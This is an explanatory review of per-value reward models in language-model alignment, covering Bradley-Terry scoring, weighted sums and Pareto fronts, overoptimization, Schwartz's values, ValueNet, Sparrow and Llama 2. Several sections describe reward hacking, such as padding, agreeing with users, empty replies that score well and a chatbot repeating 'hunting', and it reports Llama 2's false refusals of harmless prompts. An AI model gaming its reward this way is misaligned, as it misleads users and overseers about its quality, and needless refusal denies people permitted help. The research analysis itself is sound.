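# Learned per-value reward models in language-model alignment

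## Reward models and what changes when each value is scored separately

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and gives the reply a score. Developers use this score as a stand-in for human judgement when they train a language model. People can't rate every reply the model writes during training, so developers collect a smaller set of human judgements, fit the reward model to them, and use it to score the rest. A reward model usually gives a reply one score for overall quality, but a per-value reward model gives it a separate score for each named value or attribute, such as benevolence, honesty, safety or brevity. Developers can then weigh the scores against one another, examine each one separately, or aim for a particular mixture.

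### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Both arrangements use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In dialogue, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward is the score. The language model is the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply. In textbook problems, an action also changes the next state. For example, if a thermostat switches the heating on, the room is warmer at the next decision. Training on dialogue mostly leaves this out. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next, and the whole reply gets one score, so an episode is one step long. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to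 Train On?*, treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, but the reward still comes only when the reply is complete.

The usual pipeline starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. For each of many prompts the model writes two or more replies, and annotators mark which they prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard one, used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The developers then fit a reward model to the choices, typically a language model with a small output layer, or head, that produces one number. The fitting relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B, given their scores r(A) and r(B):

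P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a reply that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. The loss for each pair is −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training raises the score of the reply annotators chose relative to the one they rejected. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them. A score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning on its own, which becomes awkward when a developer wants to add several such scores together.

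In the last step reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) define the penalty for each reply as β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the reply's current probability and its probability under the starting model. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points.

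Two other training methods come up often. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and rates each against the rest of the group.

### Several scores in place of one

Suppose someone asks whether a herbal supplement will help them sleep. Reply A is long, goes through the studies and admits that the evidence is thin. Reply B recommends the supplement in two confident sentences. Three scorers rate them from 0 to 1 (the numbers are invented):

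| | Helpfulness | Honesty | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Reply B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A developer who weights helpfulness and honesty at 0.4 each and brevity at 0.2 gets 0.72 for A and 0.66 for B. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order, A gets 0.52 and B gets 0.76, so the ranking reverses. Equal weights, which may seem neutral, also favour B, by 0.70 to 0.63.

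Turning several scores into one number is called scalarization, and the weighted sum is its most common form. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. The objective in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) is the weighted sum of the average rewards, minus a penalty for deviating from the reference model.

Once a developer has fixed the weights, the weighted sum of the per-value scores is itself an ordinary reward function, which a single reward model could in principle have learned. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) acknowledges that in theory the weighted sum gains nothing over one reward, but argues that it helps in practice because several narrow rewards are easier to specify than one broad one. Any further gain has to come from weights that vary between users or prompts, or from combining the scores in some way other than a fixed sum.

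Suppose another reply, C, scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Reply B matches or beats it on every value, so no choice of weights puts C ahead of B. Removing every option that has such an alternative leaves the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one value without losing on another. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with all weights above zero must lie on the front, because a policy that did better on one value and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. Lee and colleagues note that this argument fails if a weight is zero, since the ignored value could then improve without changing the sum.

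The converse, that weighted sums can find the whole front, holds if the policy may choose between replies at random but can fail if it must give the same reply every time. Two results that seem to conflict can therefore both be right. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) starts from the result that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of a front, while *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a proof that they can reach any point. A reply D with scores of 0.72, 0.6 and 0.5 illustrates the difference. Neither A nor B beats D on every value, but the average of their scores (0.75, 0.70 and 0.55) does, so at least one of them has a higher weighted sum than D whatever the weights. If the policy must give the same reply every time, D is on the front and weighted sums miss it, which is the situation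 that *Divide and Conquer* (2024) addresses. D is no longer on the front if the policy may choose at random, because answering with A half the time and B the other half beats D on average on all three values.

Language models sample their replies, so the more hopeful result should apply to them, but it guarantees little about any actual training run. In the experiments in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, training reached better trade-offs in fewer steps when the weights changed along the way.

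Anyone who builds a per-value reward must decide which values to score, how to learn each score, and who sets the weights. The list of values may come from psychology, a company's policy, or the available labelled data. Each score may come from a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons for that value alone, a classifier, or another language model acting as judge. Developers often use fixed weights, although *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that the choice is often subjective and strongly affects the result. Some researchers let the user choose the mixture, then average the parameters of separately trained models accordingly (weight interpolation). Others train a small network, called a gate, to set the weights for each prompt.

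Lee and colleagues write the user's weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Someone still has to choose which weightings to train the policy on. In their tests, balanced weightings were enough for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, training on balanced weightings collapsed the range of trade-offs, and training on lopsided ones restored it.

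### Overoptimization and reward hacking

A reward model only approximates what people want, and training favours replies that score high, even by mistake. Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising score still means better replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n replies and keeping the one with the highest score.

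The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. (This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the drift penalty above.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance at which it starts to fall. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised the gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly beat chance.

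Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, some top scorers would be picked for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise is less well-behaved or another mechanism is at work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism, in which strong optimization pushes the policy toward kinds of replies that the reward model's training data barely covered.

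Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though they suspected that this depended on their training settings. Doing without a reward model does not avoid overoptimization either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same shape of curve for DPO and related methods.

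How far a model can safely be optimized against a learned reward model depends on the data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used proxy reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Under this rule, ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

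Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score by exploiting an error or omission in the reward, such as padding an answer or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities into a single number, so that quite different replies can get the same score. If they are right, scoring each value separately should help because it preserves more information about the reply.

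Separate scores also give the policy more targets to exploit. Each component is an imperfect proxy, and in a weighted sum a large gain on one can offset losses on the others. For example, an empty reply to the question about the supplement might score 0 on helpfulness, 1 on honesty because it contains no falsehoods, and 1 on brevity. Under weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, its total is 0.80, compared with 0.60 for A and 0.70 for B. The honesty and brevity scores are both correct by their own definitions, and the empty reply is on the Pareto front.

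Averaging gives weak protection even when the scorers are meant to measure the same thing. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data and point out that a policy can still exploit one faulty model when the scores are averaged. With a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, best-of-n sampling against the mean still overoptimized. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented this. Neither remedy carries over easily to per-value rewards. Disagreement between two estimates of overall quality is a sign of error, but the honesty and brevity scores for reply A differ because the reply is honest and long.

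With a fixed labelling budget, scoring ten values separately also leaves each component with a tenth of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues found a rule for a single reward. If it also held for each component, which is an extrapolation, each could tolerate about 2.3 units less divergence. That reduction would be modest for a large dataset but serious for a small one.

### Schwartz's ten values

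Some researchers have taken their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In his theory, values are broad goals that hold across situations and that each person ranks by importance. In *Basic Human Values*, he distinguishes ten values, which he takes to cover those recognized in all cultures, and sorts them into four higher-order groups.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
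| Power | Status; control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Tolerance; the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
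| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |

The rows follow the order of the values around a circle, so security is next to power. (Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside.) Neighbouring values have similar motives, and one act can often serve both. For example, seeking personal success (achievement) tends to raise a person's standing over others (power). Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing success leaves no time for someone who needs help. Schwartz adds in *Understanding values* that people do pursue opposed values, but through different acts and at different times. A chatbot's reply is a single act, so by this reasoning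 a reply that scores high on benevolence should tend to score high on universalism and low on power.

That expectation is about text, but the evidence for the circle, from samples in 67 nations, is about people and how important they consider each value. Even among people, the values conflict mainly in their relative importance. Borg and Bardi's *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (2016) found that between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive in the raw ratings of five samples, so people who rated one value as important tended to rate most of the others as important too. The circle appeared more clearly after the researchers subtracted each person's average rating. A classifier that gives one text high scores for both power and universalism therefore does not necessarily contradict the theory.

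The number ten is also partly a convention. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle of values to the continuum of colours, where the borders are arbitrary, and divides it into 19 values. When Schwartz and Cieciuch tested the 19 values on 53,472 people, their questionnaire measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups (*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*). ValueNet, the 2021 project that first used a classifier of Schwartz values to reward a chatbot, kept the original ten.

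## 2021–2022: Ten Schwartz-value scores as a chatbot's reward

In *VALUENET* (2021), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues set out to make a chatbot speak in line with the values of the character it plays. They asked crowd workers how everyday actions relate to Schwartz's ten values and trained a model to predict the answers. They then used the model's scores to reward the chatbot more when its replies expressed the same values as its character description.

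### 21,374 judgements about everyday actions

Qiu and colleagues found the sentences by searching Social-Chem-101, a database of everyday social situations, for keywords for each value. They took the keywords from Schwartz's definitions and added related words from an online word-association tool and from GloVe, a set of numerical word representations in which related words lie close together. The sentences average about 12 tokens and come without context.

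Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then judged each sentence from the standpoint of one value. For example, they judged whether someone who values benevolence would do or say "today I buried and mourned a rat". "Yes" counted as +1, "no" as −1 and "unrelated" as 0. Of the 681 workers who took part, 443 passed a qualification test. Four workers judged each sentence, and they agreed 64.9% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.48. Qiu and colleagues kept only the sentences on which at least three of the four workers gave the same answer. That left 21,374 sentences, which they split into 16,030 for training, 3,206 for validation and 2,138 for testing.

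Qiu and colleagues wanted attitudes that most people share, so the filter suited their purpose, but it also removed the sentences on which people disagree about what a value requires. The test set went through the same filter, so accuracy on it probably overstates how well the model would do on ordinary conversation, which includes the hard cases. The judgements also come from English speakers in North America, a limitation they acknowledge.

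Each training sentence has a label for only one value, normally the one whose keyword it contains. But the chatbot's reward requires all ten scores for every sentence, including a power score for "I have a dog". The training data contain few pairings of a sentence with an unrelated value, so most of the scores in a value vector are probably extrapolations.

### How accurate the ten scores are

The value model takes a sentence, preceded by a marker that names the value, and returns a number from −1 to 1. One network handles all ten values, so a full value vector takes ten passes, one per marker. Qiu and colleagues trained three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) to minimize the squared difference between this number and the workers' label. To compute accuracy, they rounded each predicted number to the nearest label. They trained another language model, BART, to choose among the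 three labels, and used fastText, a much simpler classifier, as a baseline.

A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label, so it gives a score near 0 both to a sentence that has nothing to do with power and to one that is equally likely to promote or oppose power. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, avoided this ambiguity by training two classifiers partly on ValueNet's data, one for whether a value is present and another for whether the text favours it.

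BERT labelled 61% of the test sentences correctly, DistilBERT 60%, fastText 58% and RoBERTa 55%. Judging from the published accuracy and recall figures, nearly half of the test sentences are labelled −1, about a third 0 and under a fifth +1, so a model that always predicted −1 would be right almost half the time. BERT's mean squared error was 0.39, compared with roughly 0.58 for a model that always predicted the average label, so BERT accounted for about a third of the variation. BERT did worst on sentences that promote a value, finding only 39% of them, while RoBERTa found 22%. A reward built on these scores will often miss a reply that expresses the right value.

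BART has the highest accuracy, 67%, but the same table gives it an F1 of zero on negative sentences. F1 combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. The two figures can't both be correct, because a model that missed every negative sentence could not have exceeded about 52% accuracy. The table likely lists BART's results one label off. Its F1 for unrelated sentences, 0.76, is close to the other models' scores on negative ones (0.65 to 0.73), and its 0.54 for positive sentences is close to their scores on unrelated ones (0.46 to 0.52). If so, BART is the best classifier of the group and its results on positive sentences are missing.

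Accuracy also varies widely between values. *ValueNet* gives BERT's accuracy for each value on the original data and on two variants. The balanced variant has fewer benevolence sentences, and the augmented variant adds sentences that workers disagreed about, which are labelled "unrelated".

| Value | Original | Balanced | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Benevolence | 68% | 58% | 66% |
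| Hedonism | 63% | 63% | 58% |
| Tradition | 60% | 61% | 64% |
| Stimulation | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| Achievement | 56% | 53% | 48% |
| Security | 52% | 50% | 47% |
| Universalism | 51% | 50% | 42% |
| Self-direction | 45% | 42% | 48% |
| Power | 35% | 41% | 33% |

Picking one of the three labels at random would be right 33% of the time, so the power score is close to chance. The benevolence score fell ten points when Qiu and colleagues removed some of its sentences, which suggests that a lack of data is lowering the scores of the values with few examples.

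The model also transferred poorly to other kinds of text. *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?* (van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it could detect that a value was relevant, regardless of direction. Its F1 was 0.59 on ValueNet's own test sentences and 0.52 on a separate collection of arguments. Searching for words from a dictionary of value terms scored lower on ValueNet (0.45) but higher on the arguments (0.64). BERT trained on both collections reached 0.63 on ValueNet and 0.81 on the arguments, so much of the original model's shortfall on arguments came from ValueNet's narrow training data.

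Qiu and colleagues also plotted the value vectors of a few sentences. "I miss mom" scored high on benevolence, and "forcing my daughter to sleep in her own bed" scored high on power and conformity. "I forgot how to be happy" scored low on every value, and they concluded that the model still needed to distinguish values better.

### Turning value vectors into a reward

They tested the reward on Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between pairs of crowd workers. Each worker played a character described in a few sentences, such as "I like to ski" or "I have four children", and the chatbot has to produce the character's next reply. The algorithm computes the reward for a conversation in five steps:

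1. Score each persona sentence and each of the chatbot's replies on all ten values.
2. For each reply and each persona sentence, multiply the two scores for each value and add up the ten products (the dot product). Keep the highest result, r, and note which persona sentence produced it. Qiu and colleagues scale the vectors so that r stays between −1 and 1.
3. For each persona sentence, count the replies that matched it and add one. This gives an exponent, γ, for all of those replies.
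4. Count a reply with a positive r as r^γ, and a reply with a negative r as −|r|^(−γ).
5. Add up the results and divide by the number of persona sentences.

The dot product is a form of scalarization, a weighted sum of the reply's ten scores in which the persona sentence supplies the weights. "I like venture", one of the paper's examples, might give stimulation a large positive weight and security a negative one. The weights change with the character, and nobody has to set them by hand. But the policy trains on a single number, and the sum doesn't adjust for the power score being unreliable and the conformity score much better. The dot product also ignores facts, so "I have two children" would probably match the contradictory "I have four children" very well.

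The exponent is there to stop the chatbot from repeating the same fact about its character. How well it does so depends on how close the match is. The table shows the sum for three replies, before the division in step 5:

| Match of each reply | Three different persona sentences | The same persona sentence three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 × 1.00 = 3.00 | 3 × 1.00 = 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 | 3 × 0.656 = 1.97 |
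| 0.5 | 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 | 3 × 0.0625 = 0.19 |

Repetition reduces the reward by three quarters when the matches are mediocre, by about a fifth when they are close, and not at all when they are perfect. Suppose the chatbot gives two replies and can match one persona sentence with a score of 0.9. Using that sentence twice earns a reward of 1.46. Switching to another sentence for the second reply earns more only if the second match scores above about 0.8.

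If the scaling gives every vector a length of 1, the usual way to keep a dot product within these bounds, a reply that copies a persona sentence word for word has a dot product of exactly 1 with that sentence. A chatbot could then earn the maximum by using that sentence as every reply, and the exponent would not prevent this.

For negative matches, the formula penalizes mild clashes more heavily than severe ones. When a reply is the only one matched to its persona sentence, γ is 2, so a match of −0.9 counts as −1.2, but a match of −0.1 counts as −100, enough to cancel a hundred perfect replies. At −0.01 the penalty is 10,000, while a match of exactly 0 carries no penalty. The minus sign in the exponent may be a mistake. With 1/γ in place of −γ, matches of −0.9 and −0.1 would count as −0.95 and −0.32, and repetition would still make the penalty heavier.

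All of this follows from the algorithm as printed, but the training code may have differed. On their project page, Qiu and colleagues offer the dataset and a pre-trained model but mention no code for the reward. The flaw may also have had little effect, since a reply's best match is negative only if the reply clashes with every sentence in the persona.

Qiu and colleagues first trained the chatbot to imitate the human replies in Persona-Chat, then alternated between imitation and reinforcement learning. For the reinforcement learning they used REINFORCE, a basic method that raises or lowers the probability of each sampled reply in proportion to its reward. The continued imitation pulls the policy back towards human-sounding text, much as the KL penalty keeps a policy near its starting model. The reinforcement learning took about half an hour on four graphics processors.

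### Results on Persona-Chat

Qiu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 and to DialoGPT, a related model for conversation, and reported three measures. Hits@1 is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the real human reply the highest probability among a set of candidates. Perplexity is lower when the model gives that reply a higher probability. F1 here measures the word overlap between the generated reply and the human one. They tested each model with the original personas and with revised ones, which reword the descriptions.

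| Model | Hits@1, original | Perplexity, original | F1, original | Hits@1, revised | Perplexity, revised | F1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.51 | 17.23 | 18.74 | 10.31 | 20.64 | 18.29 |
| GPT-2 with value reward | 16.44 | 16.83 | 18.76 | 12.19 | 19.98 | 17.88 |
| DialoGPT | 20.20 | 14.38 | 20.16 | 15.80 | 17.35 | 19.08 |
| DialoGPT with value reward | 20.97 | 13.84 | 20.22 | 18.83 | 17.01 | 19.79 |

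Qiu and colleagues describe this as a significant improvement on every measure, but GPT-2's F1 on revised personas fell from 18.29 to 17.88. The standard deviation across five runs was 0.05, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. On the original personas, F1 hardly changed for either model. *You Impress Me* (2020), which introduced the earlier record holder P² Bot, also found F1 hard to improve, with only very small gains across several versions of that system.

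The larger gains were in Hits@1. DialoGPT gained 3.0 points on revised personas and 0.8 on the original ones. *Dually Interactive Matching Network for Personalized Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (2019) suggests that revised personas are harder because they share fewer words with the reply. A reward that compares values instead of words should therefore help more on revised personas, as it did for DialoGPT, but GPT-2 gained about 1.9 points on both.

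The value reward deserves less credit for the new records in perplexity and F1. Before any value training, DialoGPT had already beaten P² Bot on three of the four scores and tied it on the fourth. The alternating schedule also gave the rewarded models extra training in imitating human replies, which by itself could lower perplexity. The published results don't include a comparison with a model that had the same extra training but no value reward, which would have separated the two effects.

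All three measures compare the chatbot's output with what a human said next. Qiu and colleagues did not ask people whether the replies expressed the character's values, or score them with a second value model. They also did not report how the reward changed during training. So it is unknown whether the chatbot learned to express its character's values more clearly or to exploit errors in the value model.

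An earlier experiment on the same conversations shows how badly a persona reward can go wrong. Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, rewarded a chatbot with four separate scores. A classifier checked whether the reply followed from the persona or contradicted it, and the other scores covered relevance to the last message, fluency and lack of repetition. When they trained on the persona score alone, a chatbot whose persona was "i like hunting" answered every message with the word "hunting" over and over. They also trained on each of the other scores alone and on a weighted sum of all four:

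| Reward | Repeated words | Replies consistent with the persona | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only | 36.2% | 34.0% | 16.3 |
| Relevance only | 13.4% | 12.2% | 16.1 |
| Fluency only | 12.2% | 0.5% | 12.8 |
| Lack of repetition only | 1.6% | 3.5% | 17.9 |
| Weighted sum | 9.6% | 14.1% | 20.8 |

With fluency as the only reward, the chatbot almost stopped mentioning its persona. The weighted sum of all four rewards avoided both extremes, though Mesgar and colleagues had to search for the weights and chose 0.40 for persona, 0.16 for relevance and 0.22 for each of the other two. The chatbot rewarded only for its persona scored 16.3 on F1, less than five points below the best result, so an unremarkable F1 score is weak evidence that a chatbot has not hacked its reward. ValueNet's falling perplexity is better evidence, at least against a complete collapse, because a chatbot that could only repeat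 itself would give real human replies very low probabilities. Milder forms of hacking could still have gone unnoticed.

Mesgar and colleagues also ran a human evaluation, which the ValueNet experiments lacked. Seven judges rated 100 replies from the chatbot before and after reinforcement learning. They rated 52.7% as consistent with the persona afterwards, up from 43.7%, while contradictions fell from 17.7% to 14.0%. The classifier behind the persona score also showed an improvement, but it classified only 14.8% of replies in the full evaluation set as consistent after training, far below the judges' figure.

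### Value scores as features and for choosing between replies

Qiu and colleagues also used the value scores as inputs to an emotion classifier rather than as rewards. They used EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, each labeled with one of 32 emotions. BERT classified the emotion from a description of the situation, and adding the ten value scores raised its accuracy from 42.9% to 45.7%. With DistilBERT, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 44.0%. Even inaccurate scores can be useful here, because the classifier can learn to ignore a bad one and no policy is being trained to raise them.

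They then put the predicted emotion in front of the user's message, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!". This helped a chatbot predict the human response, but the values contributed only part of the gain. DialoGPT's perplexity fell from 13.48 to 12.32 with emotions predicted without value scores, and to 12.12 with value scores added. The values mattered more for GPT, whose perplexity fell from 14.74 to 14.46 without value scores and to 14.01 with them.

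A companion paper, *Towards Socially Intelligent Agents with Mental State Transition and Human Value* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), used the value model to help characters decide what to do in LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game. Given a scene and what has happened so far, the program predicts a character's next line, action or emotion from a list of candidates. It keeps a graph of the character's beliefs about the scene, which the paper calls a mental state. If the king gives his sceptre to a servant, for instance, the program moves the "carrying" link from the king to the servant. Fixed rules like this one update the graph after each action, and a neural network updates it after each line of dialogue. The program uses the graph to rule out impossible actions, such as handing over a crown the character doesn't have.

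A scoring network ranks the remaining candidates, and the value model reorders the top three. It computes one value vector for the character's description and one for each candidate, then measures the distance between them:

distance = √(sum over the ten values of (character's score − candidate's score)²)

One servant's description scored highest on conformity, tradition and security, so a deferential action should be closer to it than a rebellious one. Unlike an unscaled dot product, a distance also counts overshooting as an error. If a character scores 0.4 on benevolence, a candidate at 0.5 is closer than one at 0.9. The paper calls this distance the candidate's "utility" and says the decision maximizes it, which would select the candidate least like the character. The improved results suggest that the program actually favoured small distances.

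Because the value model only reorders three existing candidates, the program cannot write text that exploits the value model's errors, and a bad value score at worst promotes the third choice. This also limits the possible gain. Adding the value model raised accuracy on actions from 54.5% to 56.4% in familiar scenes and from 55.4% to 57.5% in new ones. People reached 62.0% and 71.9%, respectively. Its effect on dialogue was only 0.3 points in both kinds of scene. Accuracy on emotions rose from 29.4% to 30.1% in new scenes and stayed at 26.1% in familiar ones, where people reached only 27.0%.

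## 2022–2023: Separate reward models for safety, relevance and factuality

ValueNet took its list of values from psychology, but developers of general-purpose assistants split the reward for practical reasons. Annotators choosing the better of two replies must weigh usefulness against risk, or completeness against brevity, and they do so differently. Developers hoped that narrower questions would produce more consistent judgements, so each component of the reward targeted a fault they wanted to fix, such as unsafe advice or false statements.

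### Sparrow: a rule model beside a preference model

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered factual questions and gave evidence for its answers. Its developers wrote rules in plain language, such as rules against threats and insults, and asked people to judge replies against each rule separately. They used these judgements to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that a reply breaks a given rule. One network covers all the rules because its input includes the text of the rule, much as ValueNet's input includes a marker for the value to be scored. They trained a second model on people's choices between replies to predict which replies people prefer.

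For reinforcement learning, DeepMind normalized the preference score and the rule scores separately and then added them. Without this step, preference scores that ranged over ten points would outweigh the rule scores, which are probabilities between 0 and 1. DeepMind also used the two models to pick the best of several sampled replies.

To test the rules, DeepMind asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking them. They succeeded 8% of the time, and DeepMind (2022) reported that its original dialogue model broke the rules about three times as often. But Sparrow did not improve on some rules, and reinforcement learning amplified some social biases. A rule model that reads one conversation at a time cannot easily detect a bias that only appears across many replies.

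Splitting harm into specific rules also made violations easier to detect. The classifier for specific rules reached an AUC of 0.85, against 0.77 with a single general rule about harm. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random violation above a random acceptable reply, so 0.5 is guessing.)

DeepMind did not release Sparrow at the time, as VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* reported. OpenAI later took up the idea of separate rules but replaced most of the human judgements with a language model's. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) breaks the desired behaviour into true-or-false statements, such as whether a refusal contains a short apology or criticizes the user. A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities is added to the score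 of a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations, while Mu and colleagues labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The method depends heavily on the grader's accuracy, which on these replies ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

The model trained with the rules scored 97.1 on an F1 measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for the model trained on human safety comparisons. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so much of the rules' advantage over human feedback came from avoiding needless refusals.

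### Llama 2: two reward models and a switch

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chatbots, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) gives two reasons. The goals sometimes conflict, as when detailed instructions for making a bomb are helpful to the person who asked but unsafe. A single model would have to learn both to judge which reply is better and to tell adversarial prompts from ordinary ones. Annotating for helpfulness and safety separately let Meta give each group of annotators its own guidelines.

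Each model was more accurate than the other on its own type of comparison, but the helpfulness model had the larger advantage. On helpfulness comparisons, it agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. That gap was wider, 94.3% to 89.9%, on pairs where annotators considered one reply significantly better. The helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons, so its results suggest that one model trained on mixed data could have come fairly close to the safety model's accuracy on safety.

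The safety comparisons also reflected qualities other than safety. In 47% of them both replies were safe, in 35% both were unsafe, and in the remaining 18% only the preferred reply was safe. Meta found that adding 10% helpfulness data improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs where both replies were safe.

During reinforcement learning, a switch decided which model's score counted:

- If Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe reply, or if the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
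- Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

Meta then converted the chosen score s, between 0 and 1, to log(s / (1 − s)), rescaled the results to a standard mean and spread, and subtracted a KL penalty. At the threshold of 0.15, the safety model flagged only 55% of the unsafe replies in Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. The tags were meant to cover prompts where the model was most likely to miss an unsafe reply.

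Three invented replies show how the switch works. The rewards are the values before rescaling, which does not change their order.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, untagged prompt | Reward, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, just above the threshold | 0.16 | 0.90 | 2.20 | −1.66 |
| Detailed, just below the threshold | 0.14 | 0.90 | −1.82 | −1.82 |
| Safe but useless | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.94 | 2.94 |

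With the switch, unlike a weighted sum, a high helpfulness score cannot make up for a very low safety score. But on an untagged prompt, a tiny difference in the safety score around 0.15 changes the reward by four points, and raising the safety score further does not increase the reward. The useless reply ranks below the one that the safety model flagged on an untagged prompt, but ranks first on a tagged prompt, where helpfulness does not count.

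Meta found that the model refused more harmless requests as it added safety data. These false refusals remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on 210 prompts chosen to sound unsafe, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The switch could cause such refusals, but they may instead come from the safety data, which contained many refusals to learn from. Average helpfulness scores stayed level as safety scores rose, although both came from Meta's own reward models.

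Meta stopped using separate reward models in Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a single reward model covering different capabilities, which Meta used to select the best of typically 10 to 30 sampled replies for fine-tuning. Meta then used DPO instead of reinforcement learning because DPO needed less computation and performed better. Those are reasons for changing the algorithm, so Llama 3 is weak evidence against separate scores.

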